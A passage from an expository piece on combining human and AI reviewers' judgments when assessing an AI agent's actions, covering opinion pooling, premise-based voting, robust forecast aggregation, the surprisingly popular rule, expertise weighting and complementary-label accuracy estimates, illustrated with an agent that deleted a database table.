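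Dietrich and List therefore recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information but interprets it differently. This would suit two engineers who read the same log and draw different conclusions. When people have separate evidence, geometric pooling is too cautious. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, consider two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in another 100. Pooling their beliefs about the coin's bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200, so the pooled belief has the right centre but is too uncertain.

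Multiplicative pooling is for people who share a prior but otherwise have private, independent information. It requires the result to be the same whether one member learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Under this rule, the group shouldn't always adopt an opinion that all its members share. If several experts each reach 90% from a much lower prior, using separate evidence, the group should go above 90%. When some members share evidence that others lack, Dietrich and List say that neither geometric nor multiplicative pooling is justified and that the group needs a more complicated rule.

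Tammet and colleagues identify a case where linear pooling gives the right probability. Suppose one reviewer says that the deletion has a 90% chance of being harmful if the table was in the live system, and another says 5% if it was in a test copy. If the team thinks there is a 30% chance that the table was in the live system, the probability of harm is the weighted average, 30.5%. This is compatible with Dietrich and List's view, because the team is combining answers to two different questions, not evidence about one.

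Tammet and colleagues also used simulations with two reports to measure how much worse forecasts are when the wrong rule is used. The table gives the loss in bits per question compared with the best possible forecast. A loss of one bit means the rule typically gave the actual outcome half the probability that the best forecast did.

| Situation | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative | Always answering 50% |
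|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reports assume different readings of an ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| The reports use independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.415 |
| The evidence is independent, but both reports have twice the justified log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.382 |

In the first situation, multiplying the odds was worse than ignoring the reports. In the third, geometric pooling worked because it understates the combined evidence, which exactly cancelled the reviewers' overconfidence. Averaging might therefore work well for a team whose reviewers are overconfident, even though their evidence is separate.

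With two reports and a prior of 50%, all three rules always give probabilities on the same side of 50%. The choice between them matters more if the team uses a different threshold for acting, as it probably should when a missed harm is much worse than an unnecessary investigation. In the simulation with independent evidence, when the loss from a review was a fifth of the loss it prevented, either kind of averaging raised the avoidable loss by about 10%.

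### When one document changes what another means

The manager's ticket creates a problem that none of these rules can solve. A ticket authorising a deletion may be weak evidence about whether an action was harmful in general, but strong evidence when the log shows a deletion. In the following invented records, two companies have each checked 1,000 actions, of which 200 were harmful.

| What the documents show | Actions | Harmful at company A | Harmful at company B |
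|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, with a ticket | 80 | 8 | 40 |
| Deletion, no ticket | 160 | 152 | 120 |
| No deletion, but a ticket | 120 | 32 | 0 |
| Neither | 640 | 8 | 40 |

(A ticket without a deletion can be harmful if, for example, the agent ignored a customer's request to erase personal data.)

At both companies, 160 of the 240 deletions were harmful, so someone who sees only the log and finds a deletion reports 67%. Of the 200 actions with a ticket, 40 were harmful, so someone who sees only the ticket reports 20%. This equals the prior, so multiplicative pooling ignores the ticket and gives 67%. Linear pooling gives 43% and geometric pooling 41%. The right answer is 10% at company A and 50% at company B. The reports and the frequency of each combination of reports are the same at both companies, so no formula that uses only this information can give the right answer at both. This example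 is based on one by Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar.

The multiplication rule works again if the team uses the ticket's ratio *given what the log shows*. At company A, 5% of the harmful deletions and 90% of the acceptable ones had a ticket, a ratio of 1/18. This reduces the odds of harm from 2:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%. But only someone who knows both that the agent deleted the table and that a ticket existed can apply this ratio.

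A company with enough checked cases could instead learn what each combination of verdicts usually means. Dietrich and List call this *supra-Bayesian* pooling, because an imagined observer treats the whole set of opinions as evidence. They doubt that a group would have such a detailed model in practice or could agree on one. Verdicts also leave out details. If the manager approves whenever he finds a ticket, nobody can tell from his approval whether the ticket named the table the agent deleted.

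The effect of a reassuring document also depends on how many objections it answers. Suppose one search finds at least one objection to an agent's action 80% of the time, and another finds at least one answer to an objection 30% of the time. Tammet and colleagues derive a formula by which some objection survives 71% of the time if each answer removes only one objection. If any answer removes every objection and the searches are independent, some objection survives 56% of the time. Similarly, a ticket that authorises the entire cleanup answers more objections than a ticket that authorises one deletion.

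The solution is for reviewers to report facts along with their verdicts. The engineer can write that the agent deleted a table of customer data, and the manager can write that a ticket authorised it and that a backup exists. Pettigrew and Weisberg similarly point out that someone who tells you their probability for every possible sequence of coin flips has usually revealed which flips they saw, so it would have been easier to ask them that directly.

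Reviewers should also name the document behind each fact, because knowing how much evidence each pair shares isn't enough when there are three or more reviewers. Tammet and colleagues give an example with three chains of reasoning, in which the first shares one uncertain premise with the second, and the second shares a different one with the third. The probability that at least one chain holds is 90%, but combining them two at a time gives 83%, because the first step discards the information about which premises the chains share.

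### Voting on facts instead of verdicts

Reviewers may still disagree about the facts. Suppose that a deletion is harmful if and only if it removed customer data and nobody had authorised it, and that three reviewers answer as follows.

| | Customer data? | Unauthorised? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Third reviewer | no | yes | no |
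| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) describe the same problem in court, where judges can find a defendant liable if they vote on the premises but not if they vote on the conclusion. Philip Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2001) prove in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure solves such problems in general.

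*Premise-based voting* takes a majority vote on each fact and then applies the rule to the results. Suppose three reviewers judge each of the two facts correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Voting on the facts identifies 80% of harmful deletions, while voting on the verdicts identifies 70%. But when only one of the two facts holds, voting on the facts wrongly labels the deletion harmful 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the verdicts.

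The known objection to premise-based voting is that it can overrule a unanimous group. Suppose a deletion is harmful exactly when it removed customer data, nobody had authorised it, and no backup exists. If each of three reviewers denies a different premise, each premise still wins by two votes to one. The label is then "harmful", even though all three reviewers think the deletion was acceptable.

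How serious this is depends on why the reviewers denied the premises. If only the manager has seen the ticket, the two people who voted "unauthorised" were guessing and should not have had a vote on that question. The team should accept the manager's answer or, better, look at the ticket. A team that knows who saw what can put each factual question only to the people who read the relevant document, and use a majority vote only when several of them understood it differently. Reviewers could also exchange documents before judging, although discussion has problems of its own.

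The same idea works with probabilities. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2014) proposes pooling the probabilities of basic events first and letting these constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them. Suppose the people who read the log think there is a 95% chance that the table held customer data, and the manager thinks that, if it did, there is a 10% chance that nobody had authorised the deletion. Under the first rule, which ignored backups, the probability of harm is 95% × 10% = 9.5%. The manager's estimate needs to be conditional because tickets may be more or less common for tables with customer data than for other tables.

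After voting on the facts, reviewers who accept every document may still disagree about which facts make a deletion harmful. The team can vote on that question directly or set a policy, knowing that nobody's answer depends on a document the others haven't seen.

The procedure also depends on asking the right questions. If the team asks only whether a backup exists, the manager will truthfully answer yes, and nobody will learn that the backup is three weeks old. Reviewers therefore need space on the form to add facts that the questions don't cover. If someone later discovers the backup's age, the team can correct that one answer and reapply the rule. If the team had only the three verdicts, it would have to ask everyone to judge the case again.

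## Can the better-informed reviewer be found when nobody recorded who saw what?

Suppose a company has last year's reports on its agent's actions but no record of what each reviewer had read. One reviewer gave a deletion a 20% chance of being harmful, and another gave it 67%. If the company knew that the first had read only the final message and the second had read the log, which includes the message, it could use the 67%. Without that record, it can use a rule that works fairly well no matter which reviewer knew more, look for clues in the reviewers' past reports, or ask them another question.

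### Choosing a rule for the worst case

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) studies how to combine experts' forecasts of a yes-or-no event when the person combining them sees only the forecasts. The experts share a prior, and each reports the correct probability given their own evidence. The combiner knows neither the prior nor what kind of evidence the experts had. The paper compares her answer f with the answer x of an imaginary observer who knows both and sees all the evidence. The penalty is (f − x)², and a rule's *regret* is its average penalty in the worst case for that rule. Always answering 50% has a regret of 0.25.

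If the evidence can take any form, no rule for combining the reviewers' forecasts can guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a ticket tells the agent either to delete a table or to keep it, the log shows which it did, and all four combinations are equally common. Reading both documents settles whether the agent disobeyed, but a reviewer who reads only the ticket or only the log will always put the chance that it did at 50%.

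The combiner can do much better if one expert knows everything the other knows and more, even if she can't tell which expert that is. The user and the engineer are such a pair. The observer's answer is then the same as the better-informed expert's forecast, and the combiner tries to stay close to it.

Plain averaging has a regret of 0.0625. Its worst case is a prior of 50% where one expert knows nothing more and the other knows the answer, so the average is always 25 points off. Adopting whichever forecast is closer to 0 or 1 can be worse. In the paper's example, the less-informed expert says 20% or 80%, and the extra evidence usually makes the other expert certain. But two times in seven, the evidence moves the forecast from 20% to 70%, or from 80% to 30%. The rule then picks the less-informed expert's forecast, which is 50 points off the better-informed one, for a regret of at least 0.0714.

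The best possible rule is a weighted average:

f = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

The weight of a forecast x is 1/(x(1 − x)) if the two forecasts are at most 40 points apart, and the square root of that if they are further apart. Forecasts near 0 or 1 therefore count for more, but they overwhelm the other forecast only if they are certain. The regret is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225, and Arieli and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee less. In the situation that sets this limit, about 24% of cases have one expert saying 19% and the other 81%, with each equally likely to know more. The combiner can only answer 50%, which is 31 points from the better-informed expert's forecast, and a record of who had read more would remove the whole loss.

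For the deletion, the weighted average of 20% and 67% is 41%. This is slightly further from the right answer than the plain average of 43%, because the formula gives more weight to the user's 20%, which is further from 50%. (The regret is an average over cases, so the error in a single case can be much larger.) The user's 20% is the prior. If the company knows this, multiplicative pooling cancels out his report and gives 67%.

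The prior also matters when two experts have independent evidence. A combiner who doesn't know the prior can use the average of the two forecasts as a guess at it, which gives a regret of 0.0260. No rule can get below 0.0225, the same figure as when one expert knows more than the other.

Larger panels make this worse. With many independent experts of the same kind, the lowest regret anyone can guarantee approaches 0.25, because extra forecasts help an observer who knows the prior far more than a combiner who doesn't. In an example from the paper, three quarters of a large panel say 75% and the rest say 25%. A harmful action produces this pattern when the prior is 50%, and an acceptable action produces the same pattern when the prior is 70%.

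### What past reports can show

A company with a long history may know how often each reviewer gives each report on each type of action, even if it never checked which actions were harmful. Tang and Zhang (2026) ask in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation* when such reports are enough to build a better-informed reviewer whose probabilities are guaranteed to be well calibrated.

Their main example can be adapted to this setting. Suppose three types of action are equally common: no deletion, a deletion with a ticket, and a deletion without one. The engineer sees only whether there was a deletion, and reports a 60% chance of harm if there was and 10% if not. The manager gets an alert only for deletions without a ticket, and reports 70% after an alert and 30% otherwise. His 30% is an average over actions without a deletion and deletions with a ticket. The engineer reports 10% for actions without a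 deletion, so the rate for deletions with a ticket must be 50%. The company can therefore report 10%, 50% or 70%, depending on the type, which is more informative than either reviewer's report.

In general, each possible report gives one equation. If λᵢ is the share of actions of type i, qᵢ is their unknown harm rate, and aᵢ is the probability that the reviewer reports p for that type, then calibration means that

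Σ λᵢ aᵢ qᵢ = p × Σ λᵢ aᵢ.

A new report is guaranteed to be calibrated only if these equations determine its harm rate. They don't in the earlier example of two companies where a ticket meant different things. There are four combinations of deletion and ticket, but the engineer's and manager's reports give only three independent equations, so harm rates of both 10% and 50% for deletions with a ticket fit them. The best reviewer the company can build from those reports repeats the engineer's reports.

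Tang and Zhang also give an efficient algorithm for finding an improvement if the new reviewer may choose between reports at random. If the reviewer must always give the same report for the same type of action, even deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

This approach replaces the answer key more than it replaces the record of who saw what. The company still has to know how each reviewer's reports depend on the type of action, and that takes much of the information the record would have contained. The approach also requires calibrated reviewers, which rules out a user who takes every "cleanup done" as proof of safety.

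### Asking reviewers to predict one another

If the reviewers are still available, the company can ask them more questions. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) considers estimates of a number that is the sum of independent pieces of evidence, each with an average of zero. Any group of reviewers may share any piece. The reviewers know how the evidence is distributed among them, but the combiner doesn't.

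Suppose the number is a harm score. The engineer and the manager both read a message worth −1. The engineer's log is worth +5 and the manager's ticket is worth −3, so the right total is 1. The engineer reports 4 and the manager reports −4. Adding the reports counts the message twice and gives 0, and the combiner can't tell how much to correct. The combiner therefore asks the engineer what the manager will report. The engineer knows that the manager read the message but doesn't know what his ticket says, so she answers −1. Subtracting her answer from the sum of the reports gives 1.

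One such question is enough for any number of reviewers who share one document and each have one private document. Without it, the best rule for ten reviewers misses 67% of the variance in the worst case.

When the overlaps are more complicated, the combiner can ask each reviewer in turn to predict the true score minus the total of the earlier answers, without showing them those answers. The engineer says 4. The manager expects a true score of −4 and an answer of −1 from the engineer, so he says −3, and the total is again 1. Asking all n reviewers one such question each recovers the exact answer. If the combiner can ask only d questions, the best guarantee is that it misses at most a share 1 − d/n of the variance, so each question lowers that limit by 1/n.

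Later questions are hard to answer because they require long chains of reasoning about other people. With three reviewers, ordinary reports can miss 25% of the variance, and asking each reviewer what they expect another to report cuts this to 2%. With 100 reviewers, ordinary reports can miss 96%. Questions involving up to ten people would cut this to 7% or less, but hardly anyone could say what they expect a second person to expect a third to expect, and so on through ten people.

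With two reviewers, a simple version may be enough to find the one who knows more. If only one of them can predict the other's report, that reviewer has probably seen more. The engineer has read the user's message, so she can predict that he will report 20%. The user's best prediction is that she will also report 20%, which is wrong.

Asking for predictions works only if the reviewers themselves know who saw what. The results also require that the pieces of evidence be independent and that their effects add together, so the results don't cover a ticket whose meaning depends on what is in the log. Frongillo and colleagues leave correlated evidence as an open problem.

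### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs only each person's verdict and their estimate of what share of the others will give each verdict. The rule picks the verdict that is more common than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect many others to get it wrong. "No" therefore gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average, so the rule correctly picks it.

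Now suppose that 30% of reviewers reject an agent's action, and that reviewers predicted, on average, that 15% would. Rejection wins because it got more votes than predicted, although 70% approved. This can be right. Suppose that 30% of actions are harmful, and that reviewers reject 30% of the harmful ones and 5% of the acceptable ones. A reviewer who approves should put the chance of harm at 24% and predict that 11% will reject. A reviewer who rejects should put it at 72% and predict that 23% will. If the action is harmful, 30% reject, and the average prediction is 0.7 × 11% + 0.3 × 23%, or about 15%. If it is acceptable, only 5% reject, and the average prediction is about 12%. Every prediction lies between the rejection rates for harmful and acceptable actions, so the correct verdict always gets more votes than predicted.

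The predictions also resolve the case that the forecasts alone could not, where three quarters of a panel said 75%. If the prior is 50%, the panel predicts on average that 56% will say 75%, so the actual share is higher than predicted and the action is harmful. If the prior is 70%, the panel predicts 88%, so the same share is lower than predicted and the action is acceptable.

The proof assumes a very large panel that doesn't vote unanimously for the correct answer. It also assumes that each reviewer knows how the votes would split if the action were harmful and how they would split if it were acceptable, and reasons correctly from their own evidence. The reviewers' evidence must be independent once the true answer is fixed.

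The rule can still work with some departures from this. If each reviewer predicts the rejection rate that goes with the answer she believes, the average prediction in the example is 12.5%, and rejection still wins. But reviewers who have no idea and guess 50% make the result more likely to match the majority. If half the panel did so, the average prediction would be 32%, and approval would win.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) points out that the rule also assumes people don't answer strategically. A reviewer who wanted the action rejected could predict very few rejections to make rejection look surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this.

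### Tests of the surprisingly popular rule

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on questions about US state capitals, answered by students and other members of two universities, but only 14% on 80 trivia questions answered by online workers. The workers' average predictions were mostly between 40% and 60%, so the rule could rarely pick a different answer from the majority's.

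These questions gave the rule more chances to help than usual. The capitals questions always named the state's largest city, which is often not the capital, and the researchers chose trivia questions so that the majority was wrong on about half of them in pilot tests. A company whose majority verdict is usually right should expect a smaller gain.

In another test, art professionals and students judged whether artworks were worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying yes, but a majority said yes only 10% of the time. Each professional relied partly on the fact that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that fact once per person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by calling a work expensive when only about 25% of the votes were yes. A similar problem arises when reviewers all rely on the same message.

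Later tests on sports and elections were less favourable. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the rule with majority voting in three studies.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
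| 110 election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 election races | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.5% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Knowledgeable volunteers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did best among people who had shown they knew the subject, but even there it gained at most seven correct predictions. Among self-described experts, it did worse than the majority. Rutchick and colleagues report that an earlier study of football predictions found the same.

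Judging a harm that is plain in the log is more like naming the capital of Pennsylvania, which some people know, than predicting the winner of next week's game. The larger gains on factual questions are therefore probably the better guide for agent reviews. But none of these experiments tested reviewers of AI agents or deliberately gave people different documents.

### Reviewers who don't know that something was hidden

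The surprisingly popular rule can favor the engineers over less-informed users and still give the wrong verdict on the deletion. Suppose 60 users see "cleanup done" and approve, 30 engineers read the log and reject, and 10 managers also see the ticket and the backup record and approve. The users predict 5% rejections, the engineers 40% and the managers 30%, for an average of 18%. Since 30% actually reject, more than predicted, the rule picks rejection, although a person who saw everything would probably approve. The managers predict the vote exactly, but there are too few of them to change the average much. The theorem doesn't apply because all 30 engineers relied on the same incomplete log, so their errors are not independent.

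A reviewer who doesn't know that a log exists will expect nearly everyone to agree with him. If ten such reviewers each predict 2% rejections and one rejects by clicking the wrong button, rejection wins because the actual rate, 10%, is higher than predicted. The same happens with any objection the majority didn't expect, whether or not it is sound. If the deletion is harmful but all ten approve it, the rule approves it too, because nobody on the panel has the missing evidence.

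The team can make the predictions more useful by telling reviewers that others may have read the log or a ticket, and how often reviewers reject acceptable actions by mistake. If the ten users know that about one reviewer in ten does so, they should predict at least 10% rejections, and a single mistaken rejection no longer decides the result. The weighted average of forecasts is easier for reviewers because they don't have to think about anyone else, but it assumes that each forecast is correct given what the reviewer saw. That assumption fails if a user says 1% because the message sounded reassuring, when what he saw supported 20%. Combining his 1% with the engineer's 67% gives 12%, whereas 20% would have given 41%.

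## How should verdicts from reviewers with different expertise be combined?

Suppose the user, the engineer and the manager in the case of the deleted table all receive the command log, the ticket and the backup record. They may still disagree, because the user has never worked with a database and can't tell what the commands did. He may approve the deletion whether he lacks the evidence or doesn't understand it, but giving him documents only solves the first problem. If he doesn't understand the evidence, he needs an explanation or some training, or the team needs a different reviewer.

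A team can separate these situations by asking each reviewer what a command did before asking whether it was acceptable, because a record of who opened which file doesn't show the difference. If the user can't say what the command did, even with the log in front of him, his approval is very weak evidence about the deletion.

### Why one accuracy score misleads

An overall score can hide expertise in a rare subject, as with the engineers who mostly had to judge emails. Suppose 90% of the actions are emails and 10% are database changes. An engineer judges 60% of the emails and 95% of the database changes correctly, while an office worker judges 90% of the emails and 60% of the database changes correctly. Overall, the engineer is right 63.5% of the time and the office worker 87%, so in a weighted majority vote between the two, the office worker wins every disagreement, even about databases.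 But if harmful and acceptable changes are equally common, the odds are about 13 to 1 that the engineer is right when they disagree about a database change.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how much human accuracy can vary with the task. The majority answer of a few online participants was right on 83.3% of questions in one test of spotting deception, but on only 12.5% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The AI model GPT-5-mini scored 81.7% and 19.3% on the same questions. Across all eight tests in the comparison, people scored 49.9% and the model 68.9%. Those averages alone would suggest ignoring the people even on the deception test, where they did about as well as the model. Some of the variation comes from the difficulty of the questions rather than from what the participants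 knew.

A team can estimate each reviewer's error rates separately for each subject, but this takes a lot of checked cases. With 20 checked cases on databases, the estimate for a reviewer who is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points. A team with so few cases could move each estimate part of the way towards the average for reviewers with the same job.

Estimating expertise without gold items is harder still when there are only two possible verdicts, such as "harmful" and "acceptable". *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on unreliable labels, learns one expertise score for each annotator. It ranked simulated annotators well, but on a test with two options per question, it estimated one annotator's score at 0.28 when the true score was 0.9.

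### The expertise problem

Early work on RLHF mostly treated every preference as equally reliable. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, pointed out that reliability depends on both the person and the question. They added a factor β to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(a, b) × (r(a) − r(b)))).

Each teacher has a different β for each pair of behaviours. When β is 0, the teacher is equally likely to choose either behaviour. A β of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and a higher β means more reliable choices.

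They tested this by having four simulated teachers, each with different expertise, train simulated robots. When the program always queried the teacher with the highest β, a walking robot ended with an average score of 890, compared with 259 when the program chose teachers at random. For balancing a pole on a cart, the scores were 756 and 396, but they varied so much between the five runs that this gap is less certain.

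Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that the simulation could look up each teacher's β, which nobody can do with real people. They also found that when a comparison involves behaviours from different subjects, there may be no teacher competent to make it. Asking only about similar behaviours raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, perhaps because very similar pairs teach the system little.

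### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease but not know what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgments, even if nobody can answer the questions in full.

Suppose an AI system investigates failures in an online shop and blames each one on the database, the network, the login service or the payment service. The shop has a specialist for each component. After each failure, the shop picks one specialist at random and asks whether their component was at fault. A "yes" identifies the faulty component. A "no" rules out one of the four, and the paper calls this a *complementary label*.

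Let K be the number of options and A the system's accuracy. Among the failures where the specialist said no, let q be the share where the system had blamed the component that the specialist ruled out. If the system is right, its answer can't match the ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them, so they match with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

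q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four components and a match rate of 10%, the system's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. Yin and colleagues instead use q for how often the system avoids the ruled-out option, so their formula is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). A q of 90% also gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one. With n ruled-out options, the variance of the estimate is

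(A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n,

compared with A(1 − A)/n for n known answers. To match the precision of one known answer, the shop therefore needs 1 + (K − 2)/A ruled-out options. This is about 3.9 with four options and an accuracy of 70%, but 71 with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. The method works best when there are few options and the system is usually right.

If the shop also has some known answers, including those from specialists who said yes, it can average the two estimates, weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance. Yin and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the estimated accuracy of small OpenAI models, averaged over three runs. The combined estimate uses the known answers and K − 1 times as many ruled-out options.

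| Benchmark | All answers known | 300 known answers | 300 ruled-out options | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 78.0% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (4 options) | 92.7% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (4 options, 120 labels of each kind) | 59.5% | 64.2% | 59.2% | 65.1% |
| MATH (5 options) | 44.2% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 44.9% |

The averages in the ruled-out column come from very noisy estimates. On MMLU-Pro, the three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points. Across these tests and a second version of MATH, the estimate from known answers alone missed the full result by an average of 1.9 points. The combined estimate missed by 1.4, a modest improvement for several times as many labels. On Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where the system was right about a fifth of the time, the standard error from ruled-out options alone was 16 points, even with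 15 ruled-out options for every known answer.

Yin and colleagues also used ruled-out options to improve AI systems. Two programs, ADAS and AFlow, searched for better ways to organise an AI agent's work and scored each candidate by how often it avoided those options. On all three benchmarks, the programs found agents that beat hand-made designs. This comparison is somewhat generous because it uses the better of two versions of the score, the raw avoidance rate and the corrected accuracy. On GPQA, the best ADAS agent scored 47.2% with the raw rate and 42.4% with the corrected accuracy.

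The paper attributes the lower score to the extra variance that the correction adds, but the more likely cause is chance or the way the search program uses the size of the scores. The correction is linear, so on the same labels it ranks agents in the same order as the raw rate does.

No human specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the ruled-out options from the answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliably specialists rule out options.

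### When specialists do not rule options out uniformly

The formula assumes that the specialist rules out a randomly selected wrong option. Specialists who choose for themselves will probably pick the easiest options to dismiss, while an AI system's mistakes tend to be plausible. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, and when it is wrong, the specialist rules out its answer one time in six instead of one in three. The match rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the formula estimates an accuracy of 85%. Yin and colleagues warn against the opposite design, where people pick the most plausible wrong option. If the ruled-out option then matched two thirds of the system's mistakes, the estimate would be 40%.

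Random assignment solves this problem, but others remain. Specialists may overlook faults in their own component. If each misses 20% of those faults, some of the "no" answers rule out the true cause, and the estimate for the same system drops from 70% to 59%. Specialists may also say "I can't tell" about the hardest failures. If the shop leaves those failures out, it measures accuracy on easier cases. Yin and colleagues mention existing methods for biased or mistaken complementary labels, but these require some knowledge of how the specialists err.

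When the only options are "harmful" and "acceptable", ruling out one leaves the other, so the formula adds nothing. It still helps to limit each specialist's verdict to their own subject. A database engineer's approval may mean only that the data is recoverable, and a privacy lawyer may still have a good reason to reject the action. But if the team treats any objection as decisive, false alarms add up. If ten specialists each independently object to 2% of acceptable actions, about 18% of acceptable actions would draw at least one objection.

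### Reliability weights in comparisons

When reviewers compare pairs of behaviours, a team can estimate how reliable each reviewer is along with the scores. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do this with a method called BT-σ, which gives each judge k a number σ_k:

P(judge k prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)) / σ_k)).

Here s(a) and s(b) are the scores of the two items. If the scores differ by 1, a judge with σ = 0.5 prefers the better item 88% of the time, and one with σ = 2 prefers it 62% of the time. The method chooses the scores and σ values that best fit all the comparisons, without an answer key. A judge whose preferences fit the common ranking poorly gets a large σ and so has less influence on the scores. In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula, 1/σ would be a β that stays the same for every question.

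The judges in these tests were eight small AI models, which compared news summaries and replies in conversations. For summaries, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.452 when Qian and colleagues averaged the judges' probabilities, 0.494 with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and 0.505 with BT-σ, which adds reliability weights. For replies, the figures were 0.546, 0.585 and 0.598. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a common ranking rather than from the weights. The best single judge reached 0.504 on summaries, almost the same as the weighted panel, but identifying that judge required human ratings.

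The weights also follow a judge's consistency more closely than its agreement with human ratings. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. The correlation of 1/σ with the absence of such cycles was 0.90 for summaries and 0.93 for replies, while its correlation with agreement with human ratings was 0.72 and 0.67. A user who always prefers the agent with the more cheerful final message would never produce a cycle. If several others did the same, the method would give them all high weights, just as the Dawid-Skene model does with reviewers who share a blind spot.

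The formula would work for people. A version that uses only each judge's choices, which is what human reviewers normally give, also improved on the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But each AI judge compared every pair of 16 summaries in both orders, or 240 comparisons per article, and few people would do that. With only a few comparisons from each person, the σ values would be very uncertain. The finding that a separate σ for each quality, such as fluency or relevance, added little is also unlikely to hold for areas of expertise, because those qualities are much more alike than databases and privacy law are.

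### Keeping weaker reviewers

A team that has estimated its reviewers' accuracy may want to drop the worst ones. Li argues against this when the team has enough gold items to learn what each reviewer's verdicts mean. An ideal combiner can ignore a useless verdict, so having more verdicts can't make its probabilities worse. With two equally common labels and independent errors, Li also proves that the best weighted vote is wrong with probability at most

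½ e^(−ΣC), where C = −½ ln(1 − (2p − 1)²)

for a reviewer who is right with probability p. A reviewer who is right 30% of the time has the same C as one who is right 70% of the time, because the combiner can reverse the verdict. About six such reviewers contribute as much to this bound as one who is right 90% of the time.

Li tested the argument on panels of 38 to 174 AI judges. Before recalibration, the top three judges alone were right more often than the full panel on JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers (80.3% against 73.9%). After recalibration on gold items, the full panel gave better probabilities than the top three or top five on all four benchmarks. But on JudgeBench, its reported loss of 0.016 corresponds to a typical probability of 98% for the right answer. Adjusting the confidence of a panel that was right 74% of the time seems unlikely to achieve this, so the size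 of the advantage is doubtful.

The theoretical argument doesn't depend on that result, but it assumes the team knows how each reviewer errs. A human reviewer who adds little information still takes as long to read a log as anyone else, so a team might do better to pay for a second expert instead.

### Combining human and AI ratings

An AI reviewer can be another source of expertise. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used one to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The AI reviewer searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common answer. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of about five online raters.

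On the 280 sentences where the AI checker's confidence was 62% or less, people were more accurate than the checker (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human majority for those sentences and the checker's answer for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which may slightly inflate the result.

They then tested whether the AI could help the raters with the uncertain sentences. Showing raters the web pages and quotations it had found raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, and the overall change was not significant. In a further round, several raters judged each sentence with only the evidence shown, and the combined accuracy was 91.3%. Later, after more practice, individual raters working without help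 were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. The evidence then made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

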